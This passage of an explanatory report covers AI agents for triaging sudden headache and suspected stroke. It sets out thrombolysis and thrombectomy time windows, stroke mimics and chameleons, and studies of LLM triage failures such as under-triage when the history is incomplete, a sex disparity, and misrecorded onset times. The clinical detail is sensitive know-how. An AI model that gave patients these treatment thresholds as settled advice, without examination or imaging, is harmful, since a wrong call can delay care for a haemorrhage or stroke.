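No agent can get the last item by conversation. An agent on a phone at home can tell someone with a sudden headache to go to hospital, but it has no sound basis for telling them to stay at home. Developers can choose whether to turn the other items into fixed questions, but the agent must not count "don't know" as "no". If the 58-year-old woman cannot say when her headache began, the agent should ask her husband, without delaying her journey to hospital. If he does not know either, her doctors should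 treat the scan as if it were done more than six hours after the headache began.

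## Stroke-like symptoms: strokes missed and strokes wrongly suspected

The time symptoms began matters even more in suspected stroke than in sudden headache, because it largely determines which treatments a patient can still have. More than 80% of strokes in the United States come from a blocked artery, which doctors can reopen with a clot-dissolving drug (thrombolysis) or by pulling the clot out through a thin tube (thrombectomy). If nobody recognises the stroke in time, the patient can have neither treatment.

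The opposite error, giving the drug to someone with a stroke mimic (a condition that looks like a stroke but is not one), risks a needless bleed and ties up the stroke team. The current American guideline, *2026 Guideline for the Early Management of Patients With Acute Ischemic Stroke* (Prabhakaran, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026), accepts some of these errors for the sake of speed. It puts the risk of bleeding at 0.5% when a patient with a mimic gets the drug, and estimates that the drug helps about 8 in 100 patients with a real stroke. It advises against delaying treatment for extra tests unless the possible mimic or the patient's situation makes bleeding more likely. The 0.5% describes people whom doctors had already examined, scanned and judged likely to have a stroke, so it is a poor guide to the risk if software sent doctors many more doubtful cases.

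### Treatment windows and "last known well"

Last known well is the latest time at which the patient was definitely free of the new symptoms. If somebody saw the stroke begin, it is the same as the time of onset. Otherwise doctors count from last known well, because the stroke could have started at any moment after it. The main American limits for adults are:

| Treatment | Time limit | Main conditions |
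|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug | 4.5 hours from onset or last known well | Disabling symptoms; no bleeding on a plain CT |
| Clot-dissolving drug, onset unknown | 4.5 hours from noticing the symptoms | MRI suggests that the stroke is recent and not too large |
| Clot-dissolving drug, late | 4.5–9 hours from last known well, or 9 hours from the midpoint of sleep | Perfusion scan (a map of blood flow) shows brain tissue that doctors can still save |
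| Clot-dissolving drug, very late | 4.5–24 hours | Large artery blocked, tissue still salvageable, clot removal not possible |
| Clot removal, front of the brain | 6 hours | Large artery blocked; NIHSS 6 or more; little or no earlier disability |
| Clot removal, front of the brain, late | 6–24 hours | As above, with selection by scan; if damage is already extensive, age under 80 and no marked swelling |
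| Clot removal, basilar artery | 24 hours | NIHSS 10 or more; little or no earlier disability; only mild damage on the scan |

The National Institutes of Health Stroke Scale (NIHSS) scores stroke severity from 0 to 42. The basilar artery supplies the brainstem. The recommendations for giving the drug more than 4.5 hours after onset, or when the time of onset is unknown, are weaker than the others.

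Suppose a man goes to bed well at 11 p.m. and wakes at 7 a.m. with a weak right arm. His last known well is 11 p.m., so the standard window for the drug closed at 3.30 a.m., while he slept. With a suitable MRI he can have the drug until 11.30 a.m., and with a suitable perfusion scan until noon, nine hours after the midpoint of his sleep. If a large artery is blocked, clot removal is possible until 11 p.m. If an agent records 7 a.m. as the onset, he will look eligible for the drug after a plain CT alone. If it records 11 p.m. and concludes that he is too late, he may get no treatment. The agent should also ask whether he got up in the night. If he walked to the bathroom at 5 a.m. and his arm worked normally, the standard window stays open until 9.30 a.m.

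European advice is similar but spread across several documents. *European Stroke Organisation (ESO) guidelines on intravenous thrombolysis for acute ischaemic stroke* (2021) recommends the drug within 4.5 hours of onset, and also for people who wake with a stroke if the MRI is suitable and doctors do not plan to remove the clot. The same guidelines support treatment up to nine hours with suitable imaging, according to *Tailored Treatment of Acute Ischemic Stroke*. For a blocked basilar artery, European experts agreed in 2024 to extend the drug's window to 24 hours. A Chinese trial of 453 patients, TRACE-5, has since supported them, with one more patient avoiding disability for every 11 treated, as the ESO's *Beyond the window* (2026) reports. The general European guideline on clot removal, *Guidelines on Mechanical Thrombectomy in Acute Ischaemic Stroke* (Turc, Bhogal and colleagues, 2019),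 predates the recent trials in people with larger strokes. An update on both treatments was still in development when the ESO's *Report of the ESO Guideline Board* (2025) appeared.

New trials can also lead an agent to recommend treatment outside the guidelines. The OPTION trial gave the clot-dissolving drug tenecteplase 4.5 to 24 hours after last known well to patients without a blocked large artery. According to epocrates' *ISC 2026 tenecteplase extends treatment window for non large vessel stroke* (2026), 43.6% of them had an excellent recovery, compared with 34.2% of patients given standard care, but 2.8% had a symptomatic bleed in the brain, compared with none under standard care. The trial came out in February 2026, but evidence collection for the American guideline had ended in March 2025. An agent that searches the literature might therefore recommend the drug for such a patient at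 12 hours, with good evidence but outside the American guideline. Hospitals should decide in advance whether to allow such recommendations.

Even within the 4.5-hour window, the American guideline reserves the clot-dissolving drug for symptoms that would stop someone from washing, dressing, walking, using the toilet, eating or returning to work. Severe trouble with language qualifies, but a drooping face on its own may not. The NIHSS, a stroke severity score, is a poor substitute for this judgement because a leg too weak to walk on may score only 2. In a trial in people with mild, non-disabling strokes, 78% of those given the drug and 81% of those given aspirin did well. An agent can help by asking what the patient can no longer do, and a relative may answer better than the patient.

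### The same complaint, two explanations

A stroke chameleon is a stroke that looks like another condition, the reverse of a mimic. Chameleons can also cause most of the complaints that bring patients with mimics to hospital, so an agent cannot sort patients by complaint alone.

| Complaint | If it is not a stroke | If it is | What helps to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dizziness and vomiting | Inner-ear disorder, stomach infection | Stroke in the cerebellum or brainstem | Eye movements, hearing, ability to sit and walk |
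| Odd vision, tingling or lost words, with headache | Migraine aura | Stroke, brief stroke-like attack or torn neck artery | Sudden or spreading onset; identical earlier attacks |
| Weakness after a collapse | Seizure | Stroke that set off a seizure | A witness to the first seconds; known epilepsy; scans |
| Weakness or drowsiness in a person with diabetes | Very low or very high blood sugar | Stroke in someone whose sugar is also abnormal | Finger-prick test, then another examination once the sugar is corrected |
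| Confusion | Infection | Stroke affecting language or awareness | Temperature; whether the person can name objects and follow commands |
| Weakness that comes and goes | Functional (conversion) disorder | Stroke with varying symptoms | Examination by a specialist; scans |

Seetge and Tarnutzer (2026) report in *Diagnostic challenges in posterior circulation ischemic stroke presenting with acute dizziness* that inner-ear disorders are the most common mimic, at 23.2% of the total. Abnormal blood sugar is the quickest mimic to check for, but finding it does not rule out stroke. Prabhakaran and colleagues tell doctors to correct a severe abnormality (typically below 50 or above 400 mg/dL) and examine the patient again. If disabling symptoms persist, they recommend the clot-dissolving drug. An agent that rules out stroke because of a glucose reading of 45 mg/dL does so too early.

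### Migraine aura or stroke

A migraine aura is a temporary disturbance of sight, feeling or speech, usually before or during a headache. It comes from a wave of altered nerve-cell activity that moves slowly across the surface of the brain, so the symptoms tend to spread. Tingling, for example, may start in the fingers and reach the face ten minutes later. Each symptom typically builds over at least five minutes, lasts up to an hour and may give way to another. Aura also tends to add sensations, such as shimmering zigzags or pins and needles. In a stroke caused by a blocked artery, the part of the brain it supplies usually stops working at once, and the patient loses sight, feeling or strength.

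These are tendencies, and many patients don't fit them. Some strokes worsen in steps over minutes or hours. Some auras come without any headache, and a rare form of migraine causes real weakness. Happonen and colleagues report that, among about 700 headache patients who had an emergency MRI, those with a history of migraine were less likely to have a significant finding. But people with migraine have strokes too, and they may well describe the first symptoms as "another migraine".

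The symptoms of the 58-year-old woman with the sudden headache and the heavy arm do not fit a migraine aura well. Weakness is unusual in migraine, her arm recovered within minutes and her headache came on suddenly. The most useful question is whether any earlier migraine attack affected her arm in the same way. If none did, her history of migraine does little to explain these symptoms. She may have had a transient ischaemic attack, in which a blockage clears before it does lasting damage and which often warns of a full stroke. She may instead have a subarachnoid haemorrhage, in which case a clot-dissolving drug could kill her. Her arm has recovered, so she has no disabling weakness for the drug to treat. She needs to go to hospital urgently in either case, and an agent should not lower the urgency because symptoms have resolved.

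### Dizziness from a stroke at the back of the brain

About 20 to 25% of strokes from a blocked artery affect the posterior circulation, the arteries that feed the brainstem, the cerebellum and the back of the brain. These strokes often cause dizziness, sometimes as the only symptom the patient notices. But stroke accounts for only 3.2 to 5.5% of emergency visits for dizziness, so doctors have to find a few strokes among many inner-ear disorders.

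Seetge and Tarnutzer report that FAST (face, arms, speech, time), the standard public test for stroke, misses about half of posterior strokes. An extended version, FAST4D, adds double vision, loss of part of the visual field, dizziness and clumsiness. In its one study, sensitivity for posterior strokes rose from 55.7% to 95%, but the added items alone caused 224 of the 434 false alarms. Ambulance crews usually do not take dizziness, headache or vomiting as signs of stroke, according to *Pitfalls in the Diagnosis of Posterior Circulation Stroke in the Emergency Setting*, and hospital staff may rely too heavily on the crew's impression.

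A normal CT does little to rule out a stroke. In an example from Happonen and colleagues, it lowers a patient's chance of stroke from 25% to 19.4%. MRI is better, with a sensitivity of 79.8% in dizzy patients, but early MRI scans can miss up to 53% of strokes no more than 10 mm across. A normal first MRI therefore does not rule out a stroke if the doctor still has good reason to suspect one.

A trained examiner using three eye tests called HINTS can sometimes identify a stroke better than an early MRI can. In the head impulse test, the examiner quickly turns the patient's head while the patient looks at the examiner's nose. With an inner-ear disorder, the eyes slip off the target and jump back. In many strokes they stay on target, so a normal result is worrying in a patient with continuing vertigo. A language model could easily misinterpret "head impulse test normal" as reassuring. In the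 other two tests, the examiner looks for nystagmus (flickering of the eyes) that changes direction and for one eye sitting higher than the other.

HINTS applies only to patients who have nystagmus when the doctor examines them. A stroke in the artery that also supplies the inner ear can cause an abnormal head impulse test, as an ear disorder would, so some doctors add a hearing test. New deafness in one ear with vertigo should raise suspicion of a stroke. Other methods test whether the patient can sit and walk steadily. Seetge and Tarnutzer point out that some patients have neither nystagmus nor unsteadiness, and no bedside method covers them.

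An agent can still take a better history than many patients get. Doctors used to ask whether dizziness felt like spinning or light-headedness, but patients often change their answer within minutes, so an agent should give little weight to even a clear description of spinning. Happonen and colleagues favour asking when the dizziness started, how long it lasts and what sets it off. An agent should also ask about double vision, slurred speech, trouble swallowing, new deafness, neck pain and whether the person can walk unaided.

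### How often emergency departments miss a stroke

Estimates of how often emergency departments miss strokes depend heavily on what counts as a miss. In *Missed diagnosis of stroke in the emergency department*, Newman-Toker, Moy and colleagues (2014) studied 187,188 people admitted with a stroke or transient ischaemic attack in nine American states in 2009. In the 30 days before admission, an emergency department had sent 12.7% of them home with a diagnosis unrelated to stroke. That diagnosis was a benign headache or dizziness for 1.2% of the whole group. The larger figure includes coincidences, such as a visit for back pain three weeks earlier, while the smaller one excludes strokes misdiagnosed as a stomach upset. Neither includes people who died at home or never came back.

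Most of the 1.2% were probably real misses, because the headache and dizziness visits clustered in the few days before the admission, whereas visits for back and abdominal pain were spread evenly over the month. Applying the two rates to all American strokes and transient attacks gave 15,000 to 165,000 misses a year. The records are now more than 15 years old. A later systematic review, cited in *Hyperacute assessment of vertigo in suspected stroke*, found that emergency departments miss 17% of strokes, and about 40% when dizziness is the only symptom. Seetge and Tarnutzer report that in 465 patients with confirmed strokes at two hospitals, doctors' first diagnosis was wrong in 37% of posterior strokes and 16% of anterior strokes.

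Probable misses were most common in younger people, making up 3.98% of stroke admissions at ages 18 to 44 and 0.59% from age 75. After adjustment for other factors, men had 25% lower odds of a miss than women. Compared with white patients, the odds were 18% higher for Black patients, 29% higher for Asian and Pacific Islander patients and 30% higher for Hispanic patients. Non-teaching hospitals and those with few emergency visits also missed more strokes. Women may more often have atypical stroke symptoms, but the records could not show whether this explained their higher odds of a miss.

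Newman-Toker and colleagues acknowledge that some of these misses follow from sound reasoning, because a dizzy 30-year-old is less likely to be having a stroke than a dizzy 80-year-old. An agent built to be right as often as possible would also treat stroke as less likely in younger patients, and would miss the same ones. A developer will not see this in an overall sensitivity figure, because older people account for most of the strokes in most test sets. Detecting it requires separate results for younger adults with dizziness or headache, from a sample large enough to give a reliable estimate.

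### VOICE and StrokeGuard

Two research systems are designed to help a bystander examine someone before the ambulance comes. Acosta, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Voice-guided Orchestrated Intelligence for Clinical Evaluation (VOICE)*, built a phone web app that guides the user by voice through FAST-ED, a scale for detecting blockages of large arteries. The scale covers the face, the arms, speech, eyes stuck looking to one side, and neglect, in which a patient ignores or does not recognise one side of the body. One agent runs the conversation and hands each item to a specialised agent. The user reports the findings aloud and films the patient's face and arms. A separate reasoning model then checks the scores and helps draft the report.

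Three people without medical training used VOICE on ten cases played by actors. VOICE recognised six of the seven strokes but mistook two of the three mimics for strokes. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from about 42% to nearly 100%. An assessment took six and a quarter minutes on average. Of the 50 scale items, 42 were correct, but the total score was right in only five cases. The users were nonetheless highly confident in the results, with a median rating of 4.5 out of 5.

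The stroke VOICE missed was a posterior stroke with dizziness and double vision. Acosta and colleagues attribute the miss to the scale, which has no item for either symptom. VOICE used speech and reasoning models from December 2024 and January 2025. Today's models would probably make fewer transcription errors and fabricate less, but a better model that followed the same scale faithfully would still have no item for scoring that patient's symptoms.

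Other errors bear directly on treatment. In one case the user gave both the time of onset and the time the patient was last known well, but VOICE recorded the onset time in place of the last-known-well time. In another it wrongly recorded a blood thinner after the user mentioned a diabetes drug, and in a third it left out when the patient had last taken a blood thinner. Two or three of the ten reports therefore had a wrong or missing fact that a doctor needs before giving a clot-dissolving drug. A physician who reviewed the reports and videos reached the right diagnosis every time, but was confident enough in only four of the ten reports to base early decisions on them. The physician also objected that "stroke likely" or "unlikely" is a poor answer for a thunderclap headache. A caller told that a stroke is unlikely might stay at home with a subarachnoid haemorrhage.

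VOICE also gave its most important advice late. In the sample conversation that Acosta and colleagues print, the user mentions a drooping face almost at the start, but the agent does not say to call 911 until it has finished every test. An agent on a bystander's phone should say to call 911 at the first suspicious answer, then ask the remaining questions while the bystander waits for help.

*StrokeGuard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness, which is that free-flowing conversation tends to muddle the record. The system takes a family member through the face, arm and speech checks in a fixed order. One agent decides whether each message is a finding or a request for help, a second collects findings, and a third answers questions but cannot change the record. Ordinary program code, not a language model, decides when to move on. Separate video-analysis programs score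 each check. If filming fails, the family member can describe that check in writing. The report marks the description as weaker evidence, and it cannot replace a completed video result.

Yang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with sample conversations. A worried user asks whether a crooked smile would be serious. An agent without the separation records a facial abnormality, although the patient has not smiled yet. StrokeGuard answers the question without changing the record. These examples show what the rules do, but not how often an unrestricted agent would make this mistake.

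The trial involved 12 people aged 20 to 39 and one actor playing a stroke patient. Some participants used StrokeGuard and the others used a paper form. StrokeGuard users took 81 seconds on average, compared with 116 for the paper form, and rated their experience 56.3 out of 63, compared with 45.5, on a questionnaire designed by the researchers. The study included no real patients and did not measure diagnostic accuracy. Since the actor always played a stroke patient, the study could not show whether StrokeGuard recognises a mimic. The three checks also leave out dizziness and vision, so StrokeGuard could miss posterior strokes even if its rules work well.

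### What an agent cannot settle by talking

Neither system chooses a treatment. A language model that advises on clot-dissolving drugs depends on other people's findings for its most important facts, and a fluent recommendation can hide that one is missing. Bleeding from a burst vessel can cause the same weakness as a blocked vessel, with the same story, and only a scan reliably tells them apart. Whatever the patient reports, the drug isn't safe to give before that scan. Finding a blocked large artery takes a scan of the arteries, and judging whether brain tissue is still worth saving in the late treatment windows takes a perfusion scan or MRI. Software that regulators have cleared to flag strokes uses such images rather than the patient's account.

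The examination matters too, partly because a stroke can leave the patient unable to report it. A patient with neglect may insist that a paralysed arm is fine, and one with a language problem may answer "yes" to everything. A bystander can check whether the patient can smile or raise an arm, but HINTS requires a trained examiner, and measuring blood sugar requires a drop of blood.

Conversation is the best source for when the patient was last known well, what medicines they take, what happened in the first seconds of the attack and whether anything like it has happened before. An agent can collect these details while the ambulance is on its way and record who supplied each one. It should keep the caller's words beside the clock time for last known well, so the stroke team can see whether "fine at nine" meant somebody spoke to the patient at nine or only heard the television.

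## Testing an agent on simulated patients

Developers can use simulated patients to test how an agent handles a vague or incomplete history before real patients depend on it. The developer chooses the diagnosis and every symptom, so the correct diagnosis is known, and the developer can rerun the same case with one detail changed. Many tests of medical language models instead use a few dozen vignettes, short written cases in which a doctor has already selected and ordered the facts. Vignettes are easy to score, but they don't test whether the agent can get those facts from a frightened or forgetful person.

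*Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts* (Auger and Scott, 2026) describes a larger and messier test for headache. The two Imperial College London researchers simulated 1,000 conversations between a doctor and a patient and gave the transcripts to two OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 and the smaller, cheaper GPT-5-mini.

### Building 1,000 headache patients

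To create each simulated patient, the program first picks one of 33 headache and facial pain disorders. Each disorder is equally likely, so each has about 30 patients. The program then sets the facts that the international headache classification requires for that diagnosis. A hypnic headache, for instance, must last between 15 minutes and four hours, so the program draws a duration from that range. It fills in everything else, such as the pain score, at random within plausible limits.

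The patient also has a manner of speaking, defined by seven traits, including talkativeness, health literacy, command of English, memory and a tendency to play down or exaggerate pain. The traits can be combined in 3,645 ways. One sample patient describes the whole headache in about a dozen words, and another digresses about a stranger's sandwich. The doctor's questions come from a fixed script. A small language model turns the patient's facts into a reply in the right manner, and a further automated check looks for invented symptoms.

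The full script covers 40 clinical features. Auger and Scott randomly assigned each patient to a history containing 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of them, so in the shortest version the doctor asks about only eight. They kept or removed related questions together. Every transcript ends with a statement that the neurological examination was normal.

The models then answered seven questions about each transcript, each asked separately so that one answer could not influence the next. They listed possible diagnoses, said whether the patient should have a CT, an MRI or a lumbar puncture, said whether to give each of two drugs, and chose how soon a clinician should see the patient. Some versions of the questions asked whether to request a scan, and others asked whether to cancel one that a doctor had already requested.

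### What happened as the history shrank

| | GPT-5.2, full history | GPT-5.2, a fifth of it | GPT-5-mini, full history | GPT-5-mini, a fifth of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis somewhere on the list | 97.5% | 51% | 84.9% | 48% |
| Unsafe triage of emergencies | 7.0% | 42.9% | 9.3% | 54.8% |
| "Inappropriate to decide" about a test | 5.2% | 13.8% | 3.5% | 7.2% |

The lists held about five diagnoses on average, so 97.5% is the share of cases in which the right answer was somewhere on the list, not necessarily first. "Unsafe triage" covers seven conditions that threaten life or sight, including subarachnoid haemorrhage, meningitis and giant cell arteritis. An answer counted as unsafe if it recommended a routine appointment in one to six months or no appointment.

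The fall in diagnostic accuracy is unsurprising, because nobody can reliably diagnose a haemorrhage without asking how the headache began. The change in triage is more worrying, because a doctor who knows little about a patient with a new headache has reason to be more careful, yet the models recommended less urgent care when given less information. GPT-5.2 did not list more possible diagnoses either, averaging 5.28 for full histories and 5.27 for the shortest ones. GPT-5-mini recommended codeine, an opioid that is rarely suitable for headache, in 9.5% of cases when given the full history and 21.7% when given a fifth of it.

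Each triage percentage is based on about 42 emergencies, so GPT-5.2's rise from 7.0% to 42.9% is a rise from three patients to 18. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the true rate behind the 42.9% could be anywhere from 29% to 57%.

The definition of unsafe is lenient in allowing an appointment within 48 hours, which is too long to wait with a burst aneurysm. But it is harsh when a transcript contains little information. A transcript with eight of the 40 features may contain nothing that distinguishes a brain tumour from a tension headache, and a doctor reading it might also suggest a routine appointment. Auger and Scott say that clinicians, unlike the models, lower their threshold for tests when information is missing. This is plausible, but they did not give the transcripts to any clinicians. They also do not report how often the models over-triaged the harmless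 headaches, so a program that sent every patient to hospital would have had a perfect score for triage.

The models could not ask questions, but an agent that lacks the onset time should first ask for it. The 42.9% therefore indicates what could happen when the agent stops asking too soon or the patient can't answer. It does not estimate how often an agent built on GPT-5.2 would under-triage an emergency.

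The triage question also had no "cannot decide" option, which forced the models to guess. But they had that option for scans and lumbar punctures and seldom used it, even with four-fifths of the history missing, so adding it to the triage question might not have helped much. Both models now have successors, and the gap between the two tested models suggests that a stronger model makes fewer of these errors. A developer still has to test whether the newest models become less cautious as information is removed.

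### The lumbar puncture figure and the sex difference

According to the study's summary, the models discouraged 100% of lumbar punctures in subarachnoid haemorrhage, but that figure applies only to transcripts with 40% of the history or less. Among all haemorrhage patients who arrived between 12 hours and 14 days after onset, GPT-5.2 advised against the puncture in 12.5% and GPT-5-mini in 18.8%. These percentages are consistent with two and three patients out of 16. If GPT-5.2 advised against it only twice in all, the 100% figure covers at most two patients.

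Also, some of the refusals were probably not mistakes. The transcripts gave no scan result, and doctors normally do a plain CT before deciding on a lumbar puncture, so "inappropriate to decide" may have been the best answer. The more useful finding is that the models still gave a firm yes or no for haemorrhage patients whose onset time was missing, although the timing of a lumbar puncture depends on when the headache began.

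GPT-5.2 gave unsafe triage advice for 23.5% of female patients with an emergency (about 19 women) and 7.3% of male ones (about four men; P = 0.025). GPT-5-mini's rates were 28.4% and 14.5%, a difference that could be due to chance (P = 0.09). Auger and Scott report an odds ratio of 3.2 for GPT-5.2, but that is the ratio of the two percentages, and the odds ratio calculated from them is about 3.9. Because every transcript described a different patient, the women and men also differed in their illnesses and in how much of their history was missing, and a few difficult cases could account for much of GPT-5.2's gap.

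The finding is plausible, since emergency departments also miss strokes more often in women. It is a good reason to test for a sex difference but weak evidence of how large that difference is. A better test would give the agent the same transcript twice and change only the patient's sex.

### ChatGPT Health and the disputed 52%

The finding that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies is based on much less evidence than it seems to be. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 30 scenarios, each in one version with symptoms only and another with measurements such as blood tests. They ran each of these 60 vignettes in 16 variants, which gave 960 responses. The variants changed the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care such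 as a lack of insurance. The service had to choose one of four levels, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now, and three doctors had set the right level in advance.

Only four of the 60 vignettes were clear emergencies, and they covered two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. ChatGPT Health chose too low a level of urgency in 33 of the 64 responses to them (52%), each time advising the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33. In a separate set of textbook emergencies, which included stroke and meningitis, it made this error in none of 128 responses. Neither set contained giant cell arteritis or a case labelled as subarachnoid haemorrhage, so the 52% rate is weak evidence about emergency headache. The stroke result covers only classic cases, which are an easier test than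 a patient whose only symptom is dizziness.

A comment from family or friends influenced the advice in borderline cases, where the doctors accepted either of two neighbouring levels of urgency. The share of answers that shifted rose from 3.3% without a comment to 13.3% with one. Slightly more than half of all the shifts were towards less urgent care, and 30 of the 32 that followed a comment stayed within the range the doctors accepted. Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect in clear-cut cases. But a headache is often borderline at first, and patients or their relatives often offer a reassuring explanation, such as another migraine.

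An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study's method "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". According to Medical Economics, the company also said in a statement that the service is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined how much the format matters. They gave the 60 original vignettes, without the 16 variants, to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They also had the cases rewritten in a patient's words, with the same facts, and let the models answer either with a letter for the level of urgency or in ordinary prose. Two language models then converted the prose into a letter. The results for the four emergency vignettes were:

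| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with an explanation and a confidence score | 16.7% |
| Patient's own words | Letter only | 20.8% |
| Original | Prose | 35.4% |
| Patient's own words | Prose | 50.0% |

The same models had under-triage rates between 17% and 50% on the same four cases. In the version written in the patient's words, every prose answer counted as under-triage was categorized as "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours". But these answers typically told the patient to see someone that day, and often to go to the emergency department if a home measurement was high or could not be taken. Across all 60 cases, 60% of the prose answers made the advice depend on something the patient had to check or report, and 37% asked the patient a question. A physician judged 20 of 23 sampled answers to be clinically safe.

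The answer format can also have the opposite effect. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency level in 25 attempts when it had to answer with a letter, but recommended emergency care in all 25 attempts when it answered in prose.

This reanalysis makes the 52% a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health fails in use, but it does not show that the service is safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself. The models they tested also generated a new answer in each format, so it is unclear how much of the difference in scores came from changes in the advice and how much from the scoring. Conditional advice may also suit diabetes better than headache. A patient with diabetes can check their blood sugar, but someone with a thunderclap headache has nothing to measure at home. Telling them to go to hospital if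 it gets worse is dangerous because the next change may be a second bleed.

Using models that do not write prose also avoids the scoring problem. In *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models*, Bontrup (2026) tested 16 "decision models", which assign a probability to each urgency level in a fixed set. The best models were right in 72.1% of 233 synthetic cases and agreed with an existing triage algorithm in 56.1% of 10,000 real cases, which is too low for them to replace that algorithm.

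The models did better at spotting emergencies early. The best one would rank a random emergency above a random non-emergency about 87% of the time, using little more than the patient's age, sex, main complaint, risk factors and answers about warning signs. If a service accepted errors in 5% of decisions, the model could decide whether a user had an emergency for about half of users, and the rest would need to answer more questions. A developer could combine such a model with a conversational agent, though a 5% error rate would be high if many of the errors were missed haemorrhages.

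### When members of the public use the model

In its reply, OpenAI assumes that a conversation will bring out what a single message omits. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* with 1,298 adults, who read one of ten medical scenarios and decided what was wrong and where to seek care. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home.

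On their own, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and the right level of care in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the people without a model.

Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, attributes the drop to both users and models. Users left out information or misread the first answer, while the models gave too much weight to a single term or answered similar descriptions differently. For example, two participants in the subarachnoid haemorrhage scenario sent very similar messages, but the model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

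The three models date from 2024, and current ones would probably ask better questions and give more consistent advice. The participants were also acting out a scenario, and someone in real pain may describe it more or less fully. But even with a better model, a user can still fail to mention an arm that felt heavy but has recovered, or read only the first line of an answer. A developer of an agent for patients therefore needs to test it with people as well as simulated patients, and to score what those people decide to do.

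### Strong results from Microsoft, and a weaker headache benchmark

Agents have done much better in other tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study in *Science* of the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors. They question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the possible diagnoses before settling on one. The system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 22% without reference materials and 36% with them, according to 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, a Korean news report. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

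The emergency result is more relevant because its cases come from a dataset of American emergency visits (MIMIC-IV-ED) rather than a journal that publishes unusual illnesses. The system also had to decide what to ask, as a doctor does. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) reports that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, that GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 did best, and that Microsoft's way of organising the panel improved results further. A developer who starts with a strong model and lets it gather information can evidently build a system that diagnoses better than many doctors under the same conditions.

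Those conditions limit what the results show about headache and stroke. The physicians were internists and family doctors, so emergency doctors might have scored above 47%. The figures also combine all complaints, so they do not show how many haemorrhages or strokes the system missed. A correct diagnosis counts the same whether it takes one question or an afternoon of tests. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the simulation did not establish whether patients would fare better, which a hospital study in Boston is meant to examine.

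Models did worse on a benchmark of headache cases. *Benchmark evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 13 headache cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* since 2010. Three headache specialists scored the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, without knowing which model had written each answer. The models interpreted pathology results well and mostly reasoned sensibly, but all did poorly at listing the full range of possible causes. Answers to two cases, which involved psychiatric illness or warning signs, consistently got very low scores. Chen and colleagues call this "red flag blindness" and consider the models unfit for use without supervision.

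Their study is small and used older models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. No doctors took the same test, so the conclusion that the models perform below experts rests on a comparison with the published case discussions. The models also received the pathology findings before naming the final diagnosis, but in an emergency department those findings would come far too late. The low scores on warning signs are still worth following up, because they point to the same failing that Auger and Scott found, in which a model settles too easily on a common, harmless explanation.

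### How a model can be accurate and unsafe

The good and bad results are compatible because the experiments measured different abilities. MAI-DxO could query the simulator for any information it lacked, and the simulator returned it from the case record. Auger and Scott removed information and gave the models no way to request it. In the study by Bean and colleagues, the models could request information, but it came from members of the public who did not know which details mattered. An agent on a patient's phone needs the knowledge tested in the MAI-DxO experiment, but it will often have to work with the kind of information available in the other two studies.

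A rough calculation shows how much the history matters. If an agent got a complete history from 80% of patients with an emergency and only a fifth of the history from the rest, GPT-5.2's two error rates would combine to give unsafe triage in 0.8 × 7.0% + 0.2 × 42.9%, or about 14%. That is twice the rate for complete histories, with no change in the model's medical knowledge. (Real conversations won't divide so neatly, and an agent that could ask would not leave gaps at random.)

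A model can also reach a good diagnosis and still give bad advice. Auger and Scott's models sometimes listed subarachnoid haemorrhage or meningitis and then advised against a test for it. In one asthma case, ChatGPT Health identified a blood result as an early sign of respiratory failure, then advised the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Such answers would pass a test that scores only the diagnosis. The 80% for MAI-DxO and the 97.5% for GPT-5.2 come from tests of this kind, so a hospital cannot learn from them how many patients the software would send home.

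### A test specification

The test should start with patients the agent is likely to meet, including people with harmless headaches and stroke mimics, since over-triage is invisible without them. For each patient, the developer writes a sheet of facts covering everything an agent must know before it reassures anyone, such as the clock time of onset, the minutes to the worst pain and any weakness that has passed. The developer then changes one fact at a time. For the 58-year-old woman with a sudden headache and a heavy arm, the versions could include these:

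| What changes | Versions to run | Failure it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | She omits the heavy arm, the neck stiffness or the blood thinner, then several at once; she answers "I don't know" | The agent counts a missing fact as a "no", or stops asking too soon |
| Wording | "Worst headache of my life"; "a bit of a bad head"; limited English; a long digression; her husband says it is only a migraine | The advice depends on vocabulary or on someone else's reassurance |
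| Sex | The identical conversation with a man | Less urgent advice for one sex |
| Age | 35, 49, 58 and 75 | The agent dismisses stroke in the young or forgets giant cell arteritis in the old |
| Onset time | A normal CT at 5, 7 or 30 hours; onset unknown; she and her husband disagree about the hour | The agent trusts a late scan or invents a time |
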